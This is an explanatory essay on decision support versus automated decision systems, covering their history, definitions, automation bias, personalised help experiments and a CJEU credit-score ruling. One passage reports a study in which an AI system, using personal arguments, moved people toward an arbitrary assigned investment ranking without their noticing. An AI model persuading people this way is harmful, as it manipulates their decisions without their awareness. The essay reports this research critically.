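# Decision support systems and automated decisions: when a human user is still the decision-maker

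## What a decision support system is and which problems it suits

A decision support system is software that informs a person's decision on a problem that people cannot, or should not, leave entirely to a machine. It may retrieve records, run a forecast, compare options or suggest an answer. The decision-maker, meaning the person with the authority to decide and answer for the outcome, can follow the suggestion or depart from it. Early users in the 1970s included bank investment managers and insurance underwriters. Doctors, judges, recruiters and loan officers now use similar software.

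A decision is automated when a system determines the outcome and no person has real influence over it before it takes effect. The same program can either support a person's decision or automate it. For example, a loan officer at one bank may consider a credit score along with other information, while at another bank a score computed by the same code may trigger a refusal by itself. Whether a customer received an automated decision therefore depends on what people did with the program's output.

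Researchers coined the term "decision support system" in the early 1970s, as Eom (2016) recounts in *Longitudinal Author Cocitation Mapping*, a history of the field built from citation patterns. Rival names at the time included "man–machine decision systems" and "management support systems". *A Review and Critique of DSS* (Konsynski, Stohr and McGee, 1992) traces the field to two papers that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote out of disappointment. One was *Models and Managers* (1970) by John Little, who built marketing models for large companies. Little had found that managers hardly ever used the models that management scientists built for them, so he set out what a model would need before a manager could work with it.

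The other was by Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), they observed that computers had spread quickly through industry since 1955 but had done little to change how managers made decisions. The machines processed orders and payrolls. Part of the trouble, they thought, was that designers blamed poor decisions on poor information, so they delivered more of it, faster and in greater detail. In their view, most managers already had plenty of information but lacked good methods for working with it.

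### Three phases of deciding

They used Herbert Simon's account of problem-solving to describe where a computer could help. In a 1960 book, Simon divided decision-making into three phases: intelligence, design and choice. Intelligence, in the military sense of the word, means searching the surroundings for conditions that call for a decision. Design means inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice means selecting one of them. For example, a shop manager who notices that a product has stopped selling is doing intelligence work. Thinking of a price cut, a better shelf or dropping the product is design, and settling on the price cut is choice.

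The phases rarely happen strictly in order. While listing options, the shop manager may realise that she does not know why sales fell, so she starts a new search with its own options and choice. Simon described this as "wheels within wheels", but thought the three phases could still be distinguished.

Simon also distinguished "programmed" decisions, which have a definite procedure, from "nonprogrammed" ones, which are too new, too elusive or too important for a standard treatment. Gorry and Scott Morton renamed these "structured" and "unstructured" because they wanted words that suggested the problem rather than the computer. They then applied the distinction to each phase separately. A problem is structured if someone can write rules for all three phases, which are finding the problem, generating solutions and picking the best one. It is semi-structured if one or two of the phases need human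 judgment, and unstructured if all three do.

Each class of problem needs different software. A computer can carry out a structured decision from start to finish, but for an unstructured one it can only supply data and useful ways of displaying it. With semi-structured problems, the computer can handle the phases that have rules while a person handles the rest. Gorry and Scott Morton expected interactive computing to do the most good with these problems.

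How structured a problem is has little to do with the level of management that handles it. Gorry and Scott Morton classified problems by structure and by three levels of management activity, from the control of daily operations up to strategic planning, and found structured and unstructured problems at every level. Choosing an oil company's mix of large tankers, small tankers and pipelines is a strategic problem, but it is structured because the economics largely determine the choice and a simulation can produce the answer. Assigning jobs to machines in a workshop, which is part of daily operations, counted as unstructured in 1971 because nobody had a good model for it.

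### Ordering stock, before and after a recall

Their example of a fully structured problem is reordering stock in the simple case where a firm knows its demand and costs fairly accurately and its supplier delivers on predictable dates. They name the standard formula but give no figures. Suppose a wholesaler sells 10,000 units of a part each year, at an even 40 per working day. Each order costs 50 in paperwork and delivery, whatever its size. Keeping one unit in the warehouse for a year costs 4, and the supplier takes five working days to deliver.

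Intelligence is reduced to checking stock against a threshold. Five days of sales come to 200 units, so the firm needs to act only when stock falls to 200.

Design is a calculation. If the firm orders *Q* units at a time, it places 10,000/*Q* orders a year and spends 50 × 10,000/*Q* on ordering. Stock runs down steadily from *Q* to zero between deliveries, so the warehouse holds *Q*/2 units on average and storage costs 4 × *Q*/2. The yearly total is

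*C*(*Q*) = 500,000/*Q* + 2*Q*

Larger orders shrink the ordering cost and swell the storage cost. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which is also where the derivative of *C* is zero, and that happens when *Q*² = 250,000. Writing *D* for yearly demand, *K* for the cost of an order and *h* for the cost of holding a unit for a year, the general formula is

*Q* = √(2*DK*/*h*) = √(2 × 10,000 × 50 / 4) = 500

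The firm therefore orders 500 units twenty times a year and spends 1,000 on ordering and 1,000 on storage. Orders of 250 or 1,000 units would each raise the total cost from 2,000 to 2,500. The choice requires no human judgment, because the formula gives a single best answer and the computer can send the order itself.

Modest errors also do little harm under this arrangement. If demand turned out to be 12,000, the ideal order would be about 548 units, and a firm that kept ordering 500 would lose only about 9 a year.

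A product recall is a different kind of surprise. Suppose the manufacturer announces that one batch of the part is dangerous. The wholesaler's stock record stands at 450, well above the threshold of 200, so the program places no order. But 300 of those units come from the faulty batch, and the firm can sell only 150. As customers return parts, the recorded figure rises. The program is applying its rule correctly, but the stock figure no longer shows how many parts the firm can sell. Somebody has to notice this and judge what kind of problem it is, for example a shortage of sound parts or a loss of trust that will cut sales for months.

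Once a manager has made that judgment, the formula is useful again. If she expects demand to halve for the year, it gives an order of about 354 units. The problem is now semi-structured, because the intelligence phase depends on a person while design and choice are still calculations. If she also has to think up the options, such as finding a new supplier or withdrawing the part from sale, the design phase depends on her too.

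After the recall, the firm can add a column for quarantined stock and a rule that subtracts it, so the next recall will require less judgment. Gorry and Scott Morton expected the boundary between structured and unstructured problems to keep moving in this way. Reordering had already become structured. A well-paid middle manager used to make the decision, but by 1971 the formula did better than most people, on average and for standard items. They added that building a support system speeds this up, because the analyst has to study how the manager decides and will find some parts of the decision that rules can capture.

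They did not think managers would run short of work, because ten new problems follow each one solved. That may well be true of managers as a class, but it does not mean that any particular decision, such as whether to grant a loan or bail, will stay with a person.

### What computers already decided in 1977

In November 1977, Scott Morton told a computing conference in Chicago that the difference between making decisions and supporting them was a key concept. *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems* (Scott Morton, 1978), the published talk, begins with decisions that computers were already making unaided. Programs ran oil refineries minute by minute, balanced the work along production lines, and turned customers' requirements into priced technical specifications. Some employers, especially the American military, used computers to assign people to posts from a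 file of skills and preferences. At large companies with a fast-moving trade, programs applied decision rules to decide whether to give a customer credit for a purchase.

Credit decisions, at least for routine sales, were already considered suitable for automation almost fifty years ago. Scott Morton thought such decisions had three things in common: people could specify all three of Simon's phases in advance, the environment was predictable or the decision was not urgent, and managers or departments did not need to confer. Nearly all his cases came from daily operations, and very few came from management control or strategy.

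Decision support was for problems that lacked these features. Scott Morton described semi-structured decisions as too ambiguous to give entirely to a machine, yet open to improvement over "pure management intuition". He claimed that a person and a machine together handled such decisions better than either alone. His evidence was the rapid spread of applications over the previous two years. For instance, the manufacturer International Harvester had given interactive support to purchasing agents who spent more than 4 billion dollars a year. Adoption on that scale suggests that firms thought the systems were worth having, but it does not establish his claim. That requires comparing the person, the machine and the pair on the same task. Medical researchers have since run such comparisons.

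He explained the idea using games. Noughts and crosses is fully structured, and a program can play it without mistakes. Draughts is too large for a program to search completely, but programs using rules of thumb taken from good players regularly beat decent opponents. Chess was still "effectively unstructured", and no program could seriously challenge a good player.

Scott Morton proposed building a system that would help a chess player instead of replacing one. In the opening, the computer could draw on a database of great moves. In the endgame, with few pieces left, the player could let the computer search exhaustively. In the middle game, which computers played badly, the system would only support the player, by pointing out obvious moves and pitfalls and answering "what if" questions about moves the player was considering. He thought it very likely that many people would play better with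 this help. The proposal was a thought experiment, but a very clear one, because it gave the player a job in the phase where computers were weak.

Chess programs no longer have that weakness. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and people can no longer compete with the best programs (PYMNTS, *Chess Learns to Live With Its Robot Overlords*, 2026). McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, reports that a program beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 to 2 in a series of fast online games, even though it started every game without one of its knights.

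It is harder to tell whether a person still adds anything to a strong program. The best place to look is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult chess programs, called engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player's account in the *ICGA Journal*, describes new opening moves that came from human ideas and were prepared well before play began. However, a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counts 126 draws and no decisive games in the 33rd correspondence world championship, which started in 2022. The draws suggest that whatever people contribute seldom decides a game between well-equipped opponents. Because both sides had engines, the draws cannot show how a player with an engine would fare against an engine alone.

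Scott Morton's claim about the pair therefore applies only to a particular period. In chess, if it held at all, it held while the machine was weak in a phase of the game where a person could help. Lending, hiring and medicine may not change in the same way, or as fast. Chess has fixed rules, a fully visible board and an undisputed definition of winning. An employer who wants to automate hiring must first define a good hire, and people who agree on all the facts about a candidate may still disagree about that definition.

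### Rival definitions

By 1980 the term "decision support system" was fashionable and its meaning had become vague. In *Decision Support Systems*, Ginzberg and Stohr (1982) collected the definitions then in use and asked what each would include.

Little's came first. He proposed a "decision calculus", a set of model-based procedures for processing data and judgments to help a manager decide. He set six requirements for the model. It should be simple, so that the manager understands it, and robust, so that it is hard to get absurd answers from. It should be easy to control, meaning that the user knows which inputs would produce a given output. It should also be easy to update with new information, cover the important issues, and be easy to communicate with. Little (2004) later explained in *Comments on "Models and Managers"* that managers naturally rejected black boxes and went back to very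 simple models in their heads. He also let managers enter their own estimates where hard data were missing, which freed model builders from a restriction that most academics had taken for granted. In early tests of that practice, two field experiments and one laboratory study found better decisions, while another team's laboratory subjects did worse on average with the model than without it.

In 1980, Steven Alter, who had studied working systems in detail, defined decision support by contrasting it with electronic data processing, such as running a payroll.

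| | Decision support system | Electronic data processing |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Active | Passive |
| User | Line staff, advisers and managers | Clerks |
| Goal | Overall effectiveness | Mechanical efficiency |
| Time horizon | Present and future | Past |
| Objective | Flexibility | Consistency |

Payroll and marketing illustrate the last row. A payroll program is good because it applies the same rule to every employee each month, and a clerk's ability to bend that rule would be a defect in the system. A marketing manager needs to be able to change the assumptions, try another question and follow a hunch, and she can handle two brands differently without being unfair to anyone. Alter's contrast suits decisions like hers, which a firm makes about its own affairs.

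A decision support system is less well suited to decisions that affect someone other than the user, because consistency seems to be part of making those decisions well. Two loan applicants with the same income, debts and credit history have reason to expect the same answer. If they get different answers, the flexibility that helps the marketing manager may look to them like the luck of which officer they met.

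One of Alter's own cases, retold in *What are Decision Support Systems?* (Barbarie, 1981), suggests that a support system can offer both some freedom to explore and some consistency. A large bank gave its managers an online system for budgets and five-year plans. Each manager could experiment with projections and compare several plans before submitting one, while the system calculated taxes, insurance and office costs automatically. Comptrollers, the officials who oversee spending, could set their own limits for what counted as an unusual expense. The resulting plans were more consistent because they used shared calculations and the bank could compare departments and spot discrepancies, though nobody knew for certain whether the plans were better.

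Three more definitions from 1980 focused on how people build or use a system. Peter Keen reserved the term for cases where the final system can emerge only through learning and gradual change, as the user, builder and software influence one another. Robert Bonczek, Clyde Holsapple and Andrew Whinston defined a decision support system as a combination of a language for communicating with the user, a store of knowledge, and a component that applies the knowledge to the problem. Jeffrey Moore and Michael Chang required a system to be extendable by its users, able to handle unforeseen analyses, oriented towards future planning, and used at irregular, unplanned intervals.

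Ginzberg and Stohr thought all three had lost sight of the purpose of supporting and improving decisions. They suspected this happened because the quality of a decision is hard to measure, while the parts of a system are easy to list. They also doubted that the new boundaries marked real differences. Every successful system evolves, as when a firm adds fields to its payroll file until it has a personnel system. A manager who studies a factory's poor output last month to correct the problem also goes through the same phases as one who plans next year's output.

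The choice of definition matters a great deal for decisions about people. An underwriter who renews insurance policies, or a loan officer who consults a score for each application, regularly makes the same kind of decision about current business, so Moore and Chang's definition would exclude the software used for these decisions. Ginzberg and Stohr's definition includes it, and they cite an underwriters' renewal system from Alter's research as an example. They also argue that the typical user is anyone who works through a decision or has a stake in it, whether or not that person is a manager.

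Moore and Chang also argued that a problem is structured or unstructured only in relation to a particular decision-maker or group. The wholesaler's stock problem is structured for an analyst who knows the formula but unstructured for someone who has just inherited the business. Moore and Chang concluded that structure was no use for defining decision support. Ginzberg and Stohr accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. If a decision-maker is satisfied that rules capture the whole problem, an algorithm can take over. If nobody can specify any of the data or steps, software cannot help. Decision support suits problems between those extremes, wherever a given person would place them. Ginzberg and Stohr preferred to call these problems partly *structurable*, and said a good system provides as much structure as its user will accept.

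The user of a decision support system decides how much structure to accept from it. If one loan officer at a bank treats a score as the answer and another treats it as a hint, similar applicants will get different results from the same software. Such differences are harmless when a manager is planning a budget, but in lending they can determine who gets a loan.

Ten years later Konsynski and colleagues listed ten features that various writers had treated as necessary, among them ease of use, interactivity and use by executives. They kept only two in the definition, that the system supports decision-makers without replacing them and that it serves semi-structured or unstructured decisions. They contrasted it with the expert system, a program that encodes a specialist's knowledge and succeeds most fully when it replaces the specialist. In practice, many builders could not make their expert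 systems good enough to do that, so the systems ended up supporting people instead, and users could find them hard to tell from decision support systems.

### "Not possible or not desirable"

Ginzberg and Stohr's own definition of a decision support system covers any computer-based information system that supports decisions where it is "not possible or not desirable" for an automated system to perform the whole process. Automation may be impossible with the technology available at the time, but whether it is desirable depends on who ought to decide, and that may be a person even when a program works well.

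They included desirability in their definition but made little use of it. In discussing structure, they reason that if someone can specify the complete process, no judgment is required and support "is not an issue". That is right for spare parts. As a general rule, it would make half of their definition redundant, because no decision that a machine *could* make would ever be reserved for a person. Perhaps this seemed a minor point in 1982, when technical limits already ruled out automating most decisions.

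Those limits have since moved a long way, and in chess any engine would now improve a player's moves. Ordinary tournaments still forbid players to consult one, because the point of the event is that people play it. Better engines will not weaken that reason for leaving the moves to people. Players use engines instead as tutors and to prepare for games. TechSpot reports that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, has taken up a form of chess with randomised starting positions, which make memorised engine analysis largely useless.

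The reasons for keeping a person involved in decisions about loans, jobs or prison are more varied than in games. Some are doubts about accuracy. A bank may want an officer to look at each refusal because the system could miss an unusual case, as the stock program missed the recall. This reason weakens as the system gets better at unusual cases. Other reasons concern the person affected by the decision. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan may want a human being who can hear an objection, change the outcome and take responsibility for it, which a more accurate score doesn't provide. European law limits fully automated decisions in some circumstances, including lending, even though computers have been able to make such decisions since the 1970s.

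As machines improve, the case for decision support becomes harder to defend, and it has to rest more on whether human decisions are desirable and less on what machines cannot do. While the software is worse than its user, letting the user overrule it prevents mistakes and has no downside. Once the software is right more often, overruling it will on average make the outcome worse, unless the user has information the software lacks or can tell when it has gone wrong. Anyone who still wants a person to decide must either show that users have that information or ability, or argue that a human decision is worth some extra errors.

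Support can also turn into automation without anybody making that argument. Little quotes an email from Marshall Fisher, who had built models for routing vehicles and stocking shops and had seen companies use models in two ways. Some ran fully automatically, such as programs that set order points for millions of items in stores, and these could be complex as long as they were accurate and the company had validated them. Others worked under a manager's direction, and there simple, transparent models always did better, because managers would not carry out recommendations they did not understand. Fisher noted that after a while a user may tire of looking after the system and come to know more precisely what he or she wants, and the company can sometimes switch to running it automatically. This is sensible for a shop's stock, but the user's fatigue is a poor reason to automate decisions about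 people. The change may also happen unannounced, when the user stays at the desk but stops checking the recommendations.

Rubber-stamping means approving a system's output without weighing it. People in organisations approved recommendations this way long before software produced them. Ginzberg and Stohr observed that top managers are more often "decision ratifiers" than decision-makers, since their staff bring them a recommendation with its reasons and they accept it. In that case, the staff have at least done the search, considered the options and made a choice. When a program produces the recommendation and an official approves it unread, nobody has done that work, so the decision is automated even though an official signed it.

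Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence shows that the output is wrong. It can mislead even a user who reviews the evidence. For example, a manager at the wholesaler might see 450 units on the screen and conclude that there is enough stock, trusting the screen over the recall notice in front of her.

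## Recommendations for oneself and advice for deciding about others

In *Categorizing Algorithmic Recommendations*, Fabbri and Salgado argue that the content of the advice is not enough to tell a recommender system from a decision support system. They compare a watch that measures a runner's heart rate and suggests a better one with a monitor that gives a surgeon the same suggestion for an anaesthetised patient. The runner decides whether to follow the advice and lives with the result herself, whereas the surgeon decides for the patient, who lives with the result.

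Fabbri had earlier proposed distinguishing decision support systems from recommenders by their content. A decision support system would advise on one specific matter, such as therapy for lung cancer, while a recommender would cover many, as when a news site picks the day's stories for a reader. But heart-rate advice is equally specific for the runner and the surgeon, so both devices would fall in the same class.

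### The system-agent-patient test

Fabbri and Salgado ask instead who has the responsibility and autonomy to decide whether to follow the recommendation. They distinguish three roles. The system (S) is the technology that produces the recommendation. The agent (A) evaluates it and decides whether to follow it, so a human agent is the decision-maker. The patient (P) is the person who directly bears the consequences, and need not be a medical patient.

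| Kind of system | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender system | A = P and S ≠ A | A YouTube user picks a video from a suggested list and watches it |
| Decision support system | S ≠ A, S ≠ P and A ≠ P | A judge sets a sentence after seeing a score for the risk of reoffending |
| Automated decision-making system | S = A and A ≠ P | An algorithm sets pupils' final grades |

The last example comes from Britain in 2020, when the pandemic prevented final school exams. An algorithm from the regulator Ofqual assigned the A-level grades that determine university admission, and its output went directly to pupils, without teachers or schools as intermediaries. The authorities dropped the results after the algorithm turned out to be biased.

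A recommender can influence its user, but she still makes the final decision about her own affairs. The pupils did not have that choice, and neither does a defendant whose judge has read a score. The test captures this difference well in clear cases, but some cases are harder.

### A patient, a manager and an official

Suppose a woman with cancer must choose between surgery and radiotherapy, and a website sets out the risks of each. She decides and bears the consequences, so under the test the website is a recommender, like YouTube. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) counts patient decision aids as decision support, together with voter guides and consumer guides. Ginzberg and Stohr's definition also supports that label, because it is not desirable for a program to make this choice for her. "Decision support" therefore seems the better name. The test is still right that the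 choice should follow her own values, so two women with the same tumour can choose differently without either being treated unfairly.

The case of a manager who decides for a firm is harder to classify. *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Cabrera, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) defines decision support as help for "an individual or an organization", and one of its examples is software that evaluates a company's investment options. If the manager is the agent and the firm is the patient, the software is a decision support system. But one could also say that the firm decides, through its manager, and bears the result. Agent and patient are then the same, and most of the management systems of the 1970s would count as recommenders.

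It helps to look at each decision separately. A marketing budget mainly affects the firm, while a list of redundancies affects the people on it, even if the same manager prepares both with the same software.

The third hard case is an official who always follows the score. In Fabbri and Salgado's account, the agent *evaluates* the recommendation. If the official only rubber-stamps it, the system fills the agent's role and the decision counts as automated. Fabbri and Salgado also repeat Fabbri's earlier remark that decision support often leaves human decisions "determined rather than supported".

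However, an official who agrees with every score may still have checked every file. Suppose the system has a 1 per cent chance of making an obvious mistake in each file, independently of the others. The chance that it makes no such mistake in 200 files is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so a careful official could well find nothing to change. For 1,000 files, the chance is less than one in 20,000. Zero overrides in that many files would be strong evidence that nobody was checking, provided the assumed error rate is about right.

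The test also gives an odd result when software acts for its own user. A music service that plays the next song without asking is both system and agent, and the listener is the patient, so the choice of song counts as an automated decision. Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015) discuss this case in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems* and would often call such software an agent working on a person's behalf. This decision is harmless because the listener can skip the song.

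### Recommenders as a kind of decision support

In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) instead classify AI-driven recommenders as the subset of decision support systems in which an AI algorithm recommends a specific course of action. On this view, the surgeon's monitor and the runner's watch are both recommenders, and so both are decision support systems.

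Stohr and Viswanathan (1998), in *Recommendation Systems*, had reached a similar classification when online shopping was new. They divided decision technologies into those that make decisions, such as automatic stock control, and those that support them, and placed recommendation systems in the second group. They argued that a simple decision can become unstructured when there is too much information and too little time to process it. Choosing a book, for example, is easy in a small shop but much harder in a catalogue of millions. They also expected such systems to help with major decisions, such as a corporation's equipment purchases.

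The two classifications are compatible because they use different criteria. Srivastava and Feigh classify software by what it does for its user, while Fabbri and Salgado classify it by how the user is related to the person affected. A film recommender can be decision support in the broad sense, but it differs from a judge's risk score in a way that matters to the defendant, since viewers choose for themselves and the judge decides about someone else. The broad classification becomes risky when a designer applies a method that works for films to decisions about other people.

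Recommender systems start from the user's taste. Jameson and colleagues assume, as an idealisation, that a recommender should help people make choices that they themselves will be satisfied with in the end. By that standard, nothing has gone wrong if a user rejects a suggestion and is happy with something else. Content-based recommenders suggest items with features similar to those of items the user liked before. Collaborative filtering uses other people's ratings. If Anna and Ben agree about twenty films, and Ben loved another that Anna has not seen, the program suggests it to Anna.

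Stohr and Viswanathan describe an early commercial example, a news service for business executives. Each executive first gave a simple description of their interests, then rated every article as high, medium or low in relevance, and the system used the ratings to adjust the executive's profile. Eventually, as many as 80 per cent of the articles an executive received were reportedly of medium or high relevance.

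Such a system learns from the user's ratings, and those ratings also measure how well it works. This suits a viewer choosing a film, because she is choosing for her own enjoyment. If the system recommends horror to her and comedies to her neighbour, neither has reason to complain.

### Two officers and one application

Suppose two officers at a city council decide on hardship grants. A program scores each application for need, from 0 to 100, and one family's application scores 60. The first officer has usually granted applications that score above 50, and the second those that score above 70.

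If a designer fits the tool to each officer's past decisions, as one would for films, it will advise the first officer to grant the application and the second to refuse it. Both officers will probably like the tool and will seldom override it, so by the standards of a recommender it works perfectly. But whether the family gets the money will depend on which officer handles the application. If scores are spread evenly over the scale, this will be true for one in five applicants, those who score between 50 and 70.

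A tool with a single threshold gives both officers the same advice, which at a threshold of 55 is to grant the application. The stricter officer may think this too generous and override it, so uniform advice does not guarantee uniform outcomes. But the council can see who departs from the threshold and ask why. The fitted tool hides this disagreement because its advice matches each officer's own standard.

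Somebody has to choose the threshold. At a threshold of 65, both officers would refuse the same family if they followed the advice. With the fitted tool, the council never has to choose a threshold, because each officer has already chosen one privately. Families in equal need can reasonably object to this, and their objection is the main argument for uniform standards.

*Consistent but Biased* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation with language models, where a clinical department ruled on cases for surgery under chairs with different personalities. The chair's personality shifted the threshold for surgery, but the chairs, like the two officers, broadly agreed about which cases were stronger.

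The simulation also shows why consistency is not enough. When the chair had no personality, three runs of the same case all agreed only 50 per cent of the time. An autocratic chair raised this to 85 per cent and an avoidant one to 90 per cent. But these chairs also pushed the rulings heavily towards the same answer. Random rulings in the same proportions would have agreed 81 and 86 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent without a personality. A council that adopts one threshold still has to show that it is a good one, because an officer who refuses everyone is also consistent.

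It is easy to learn an officer's cut-off from many scored decisions, but harder to copy subtler habits of judgment. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested whether language models could predict one evaluator's judgments of harmlessness and helpfulness from that person's earlier judgments. With eight examples, the models matched the evaluator 50.1 per cent of the time on harmlessness, against 46.0 per cent when the examples came from other evaluators. For helpfulness, the figures were 52.5 and 48.3 per cent. The models had learned only a little that was specific to the evaluator. In a related comparison on harmlessness, always guessing the evaluator's most common answer did slightly better than the models.

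### Changing the help or changing the standard

The fitted tool is a problem because it personalises the criteria and thresholds that decide a case. A designer can instead personalise the form of help: what the tool shows, when it shows it and how it explains its results. One officer might want a short summary and another the full calculation, while both apply the same threshold.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with a medical example. Its software lets a user set the values that a language model applies to a decision. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. With no value setting, the model chooses to treat the thief first because of the severity of the injuries. When the user selects a high setting for "moral desert", the model chooses to treat the other person first because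 that person has more "moral merit".

On a set of triage questions covering six values, such as fairness and risk aversion, the same model chose the answer that matched the selected value 75 per cent of the time with a value setting and 50 per cent without one. Ravichandran and colleagues want users to be able to trust that a system reflects their values. In triage, though, the user is deciding about someone else. If two medics at one hospital chose different settings, an injured person's place in the queue would depend on which medic arrived. The hospital could instead use the same feature to choose one setting for all its staff.

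Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the general case for fitting AI systems to individuals. Developers usually train a model on many people's combined preferences, and Gârbacea argues that the result suits an average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of people prefer direct answers and 40 per cent want careful caveats, training on the average serves the minority badly. Many of Gârbacea's examples concern the form of help, such as whether an explanation uses formal notation or an analogy. To answer the objection that society also needs shared standards, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which keeps universal safety constraints fixed while respecting legitimate individual differences. A council could similarly keep its grant criteria fixed and let officers choose how the tool presents a case.

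The case for personalising the standard as well is stronger when users decide for themselves. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared language models' access decisions with 14,682 that users had made. Two generic models matched the individual user's decision about 66 and 67 per cent of the time, and personal differences could account for much of the remaining disagreement. Personalised versions made fewer insecure decisions overall, but one of the models made more of them on sensitive tasks, so even a tool that serves only its own user may need some fixed limits.

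### Experiments on personalised help

Several groups have tested whether people decide better when software adjusts the form of help to them. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that learns which help each person needs while that person is working. For every new question *x*, it estimates how often the user *h* would go wrong with each available form of help *A*, and it aims for the form with the lowest expected error:

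best help for *x* = the *A* that minimises *r*(*x*, *A*; *h*)

One version of Modiste estimates *r* by averaging the user's errors on the most similar earlier questions. It also tries out forms of help that it has little data on. Suppose a user gets 40 per cent of biology questions wrong alone and 20 per cent wrong when she sees a language model's answer. In mathematics, she gets 10 per cent wrong alone and 30 per cent wrong with the model's answer. Modiste should learn to show her the model's answer in biology and hide it in mathematics.

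Bhatt and colleagues tried this with 80 people. Thirty classified 100 animal pictures each, either alone, with a model's prediction or with other people's answers. The researchers deliberately corrupted some kinds of picture for the model and others for the human panel, so that no single form of help was always best. The version of Modiste just described led to clearly fewer errors than any fixed form of help, and fewer than a policy learned from other users. The other fifty answered 60 knowledge questions each, with or without a language model. They did better with Modiste than alone, but no better than when they were always shown the model's answer, because most people benefited from seeing that answer.

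The picture result is a proof of concept, with only five people in each group and a task designed to reward personalisation. The knowledge result may be closer to ordinary work, where one form of help is often best for nearly everyone. The language model dated from 2022 and was weak at elementary mathematics. Current models no longer have this weakness, so there would now be even less reason to hide their answers to such questions.

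Modiste gives people different help but scores them all against the same correct answers, so successful personalisation brings their decisions closer together. The tool fitted to the two officers instead learns to match each officer, which preserves the differences between their decisions. Modiste's approach works because it gets immediate feedback on whether an answer was right. A council may never learn whether it should have given a family a grant, so to use this approach it would have to supply its own agreed answers for a set of training cases.

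*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tailored help to people's need for cognition, a personality trait that is roughly how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Participants chose suitable exercises for fictional people. The software could give no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. The researchers used records from 142 participants to compute which help led to the most accurate decisions and which led to the most learning, separately for people high and low in the trait.

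They then tested the results on 316 people. Each answered 21 questions with the software's help, and the simulated AI was wrong on six of them. People high and low in need for cognition were both more accurate with help chosen for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Those high in the trait reached 75 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for people alone and 71 per cent for the AI alone. A second experiment with 964 people confirmed the gain in accuracy. Learning was harder to improve, and help chosen for learning taught people more than help chosen for accuracy only among those low in the trait, and only in the first experiment.

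It is less clear that *personalising* the help produced the gain. When the goal was accuracy, the best mix of help did not differ significantly between the two personality groups. For both groups, it tended to be no help when the AI was wrong and a recommendation with an explanation when it was right. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from fitting the help to the question rather than to the person.

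Personality may also be a poor guide to how someone will use advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's tendency to rely too much on AI was stable throughout the study, but only marginally related to personality traits, including need for cognition. That favours tools that track users' behaviour and adapt to it during use.

Another possibility is to let people choose their own aids. Atwell and Twyman asked 947 people to predict an American inflation figure two days or less before its release in December 2021. Some got one of three aids at random: a forecast chart, a summary from the central bank, or a breakdown of prices by category. Others could pick one aid themselves, and a third group could pick as many as they liked. People with a random aid guessed 8.66 per cent on average, those who picked one guessed 7.97, and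 those who could pick several guessed 7.80. The true figure was 6.8 per cent. Choice also made the group's average more accurate in a second experiment, in which people estimated the number of sweets in a bowl.

The group averages were good even though few people sought out the best aid. In the inflation task, most of those who picked a single aid chose the forecast chart, and fewer than a fifth chose the central bank's summary, which gave the most accurate group estimates. The averages were good partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the sweets task, people who could view several aids produced a better average than those with a random aid, yet their individual errors were slightly larger. Cancellation is useful to a committee that averages its members' estimates, but it does not help a family whose application goes to one officer, because an overly generous grant to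 someone else does not make up for a wrongful refusal.

### When the framing changes the decision

The evidence so far suggests that an institution can safely adapt the form of help as long as the standard stays fixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) complicates this conclusion. In its experiment, 240 people with some investing experience ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI system, and ranked them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order was defensible.

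The AI system argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned regardless of the participant's own view. It used the same evidence in the same order for everyone. For half the participants, it matched its speaking style to their personality. For an independently chosen half, it tied the arguments to details of their lives, such as their job, age, income or household.

Among people who heard personal arguments, 59.2 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others. Those who heard them also moved further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the manner of speaking had no reliable effect after correction for the number of comparisons. People who heard the personal arguments felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. Because the AI's assigned ranking was arbitrary, moving towards it did not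 indicate a better decision.

These people were ranking investments in an experiment, and an officer bound by written criteria may be harder to influence. But some applications for hardship grants are borderline, and either decision is defensible. Suppose the council's tool uses one threshold for everyone but adapts its explanations to each officer's values. It might stress the limited budget to an officer who cares about thrift, and the children in the household to one who cares about family. The officers could then again reach different decisions on the same application, despite having the same score, evidence and threshold.

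Asking officers whether they like or trust the tool would not reveal this, because the participants' ratings barely changed when their decisions did. The council would have to give the same test applications to officers who see different versions of the tool's help, and compare their decisions.

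## German credit scores and the EU rule on automated decisions

Banks often buy credit scores from another company. When a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, it is not obvious whether the bank or the scoring company made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a dispute about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision, even though it is the bank that refuses the loan.

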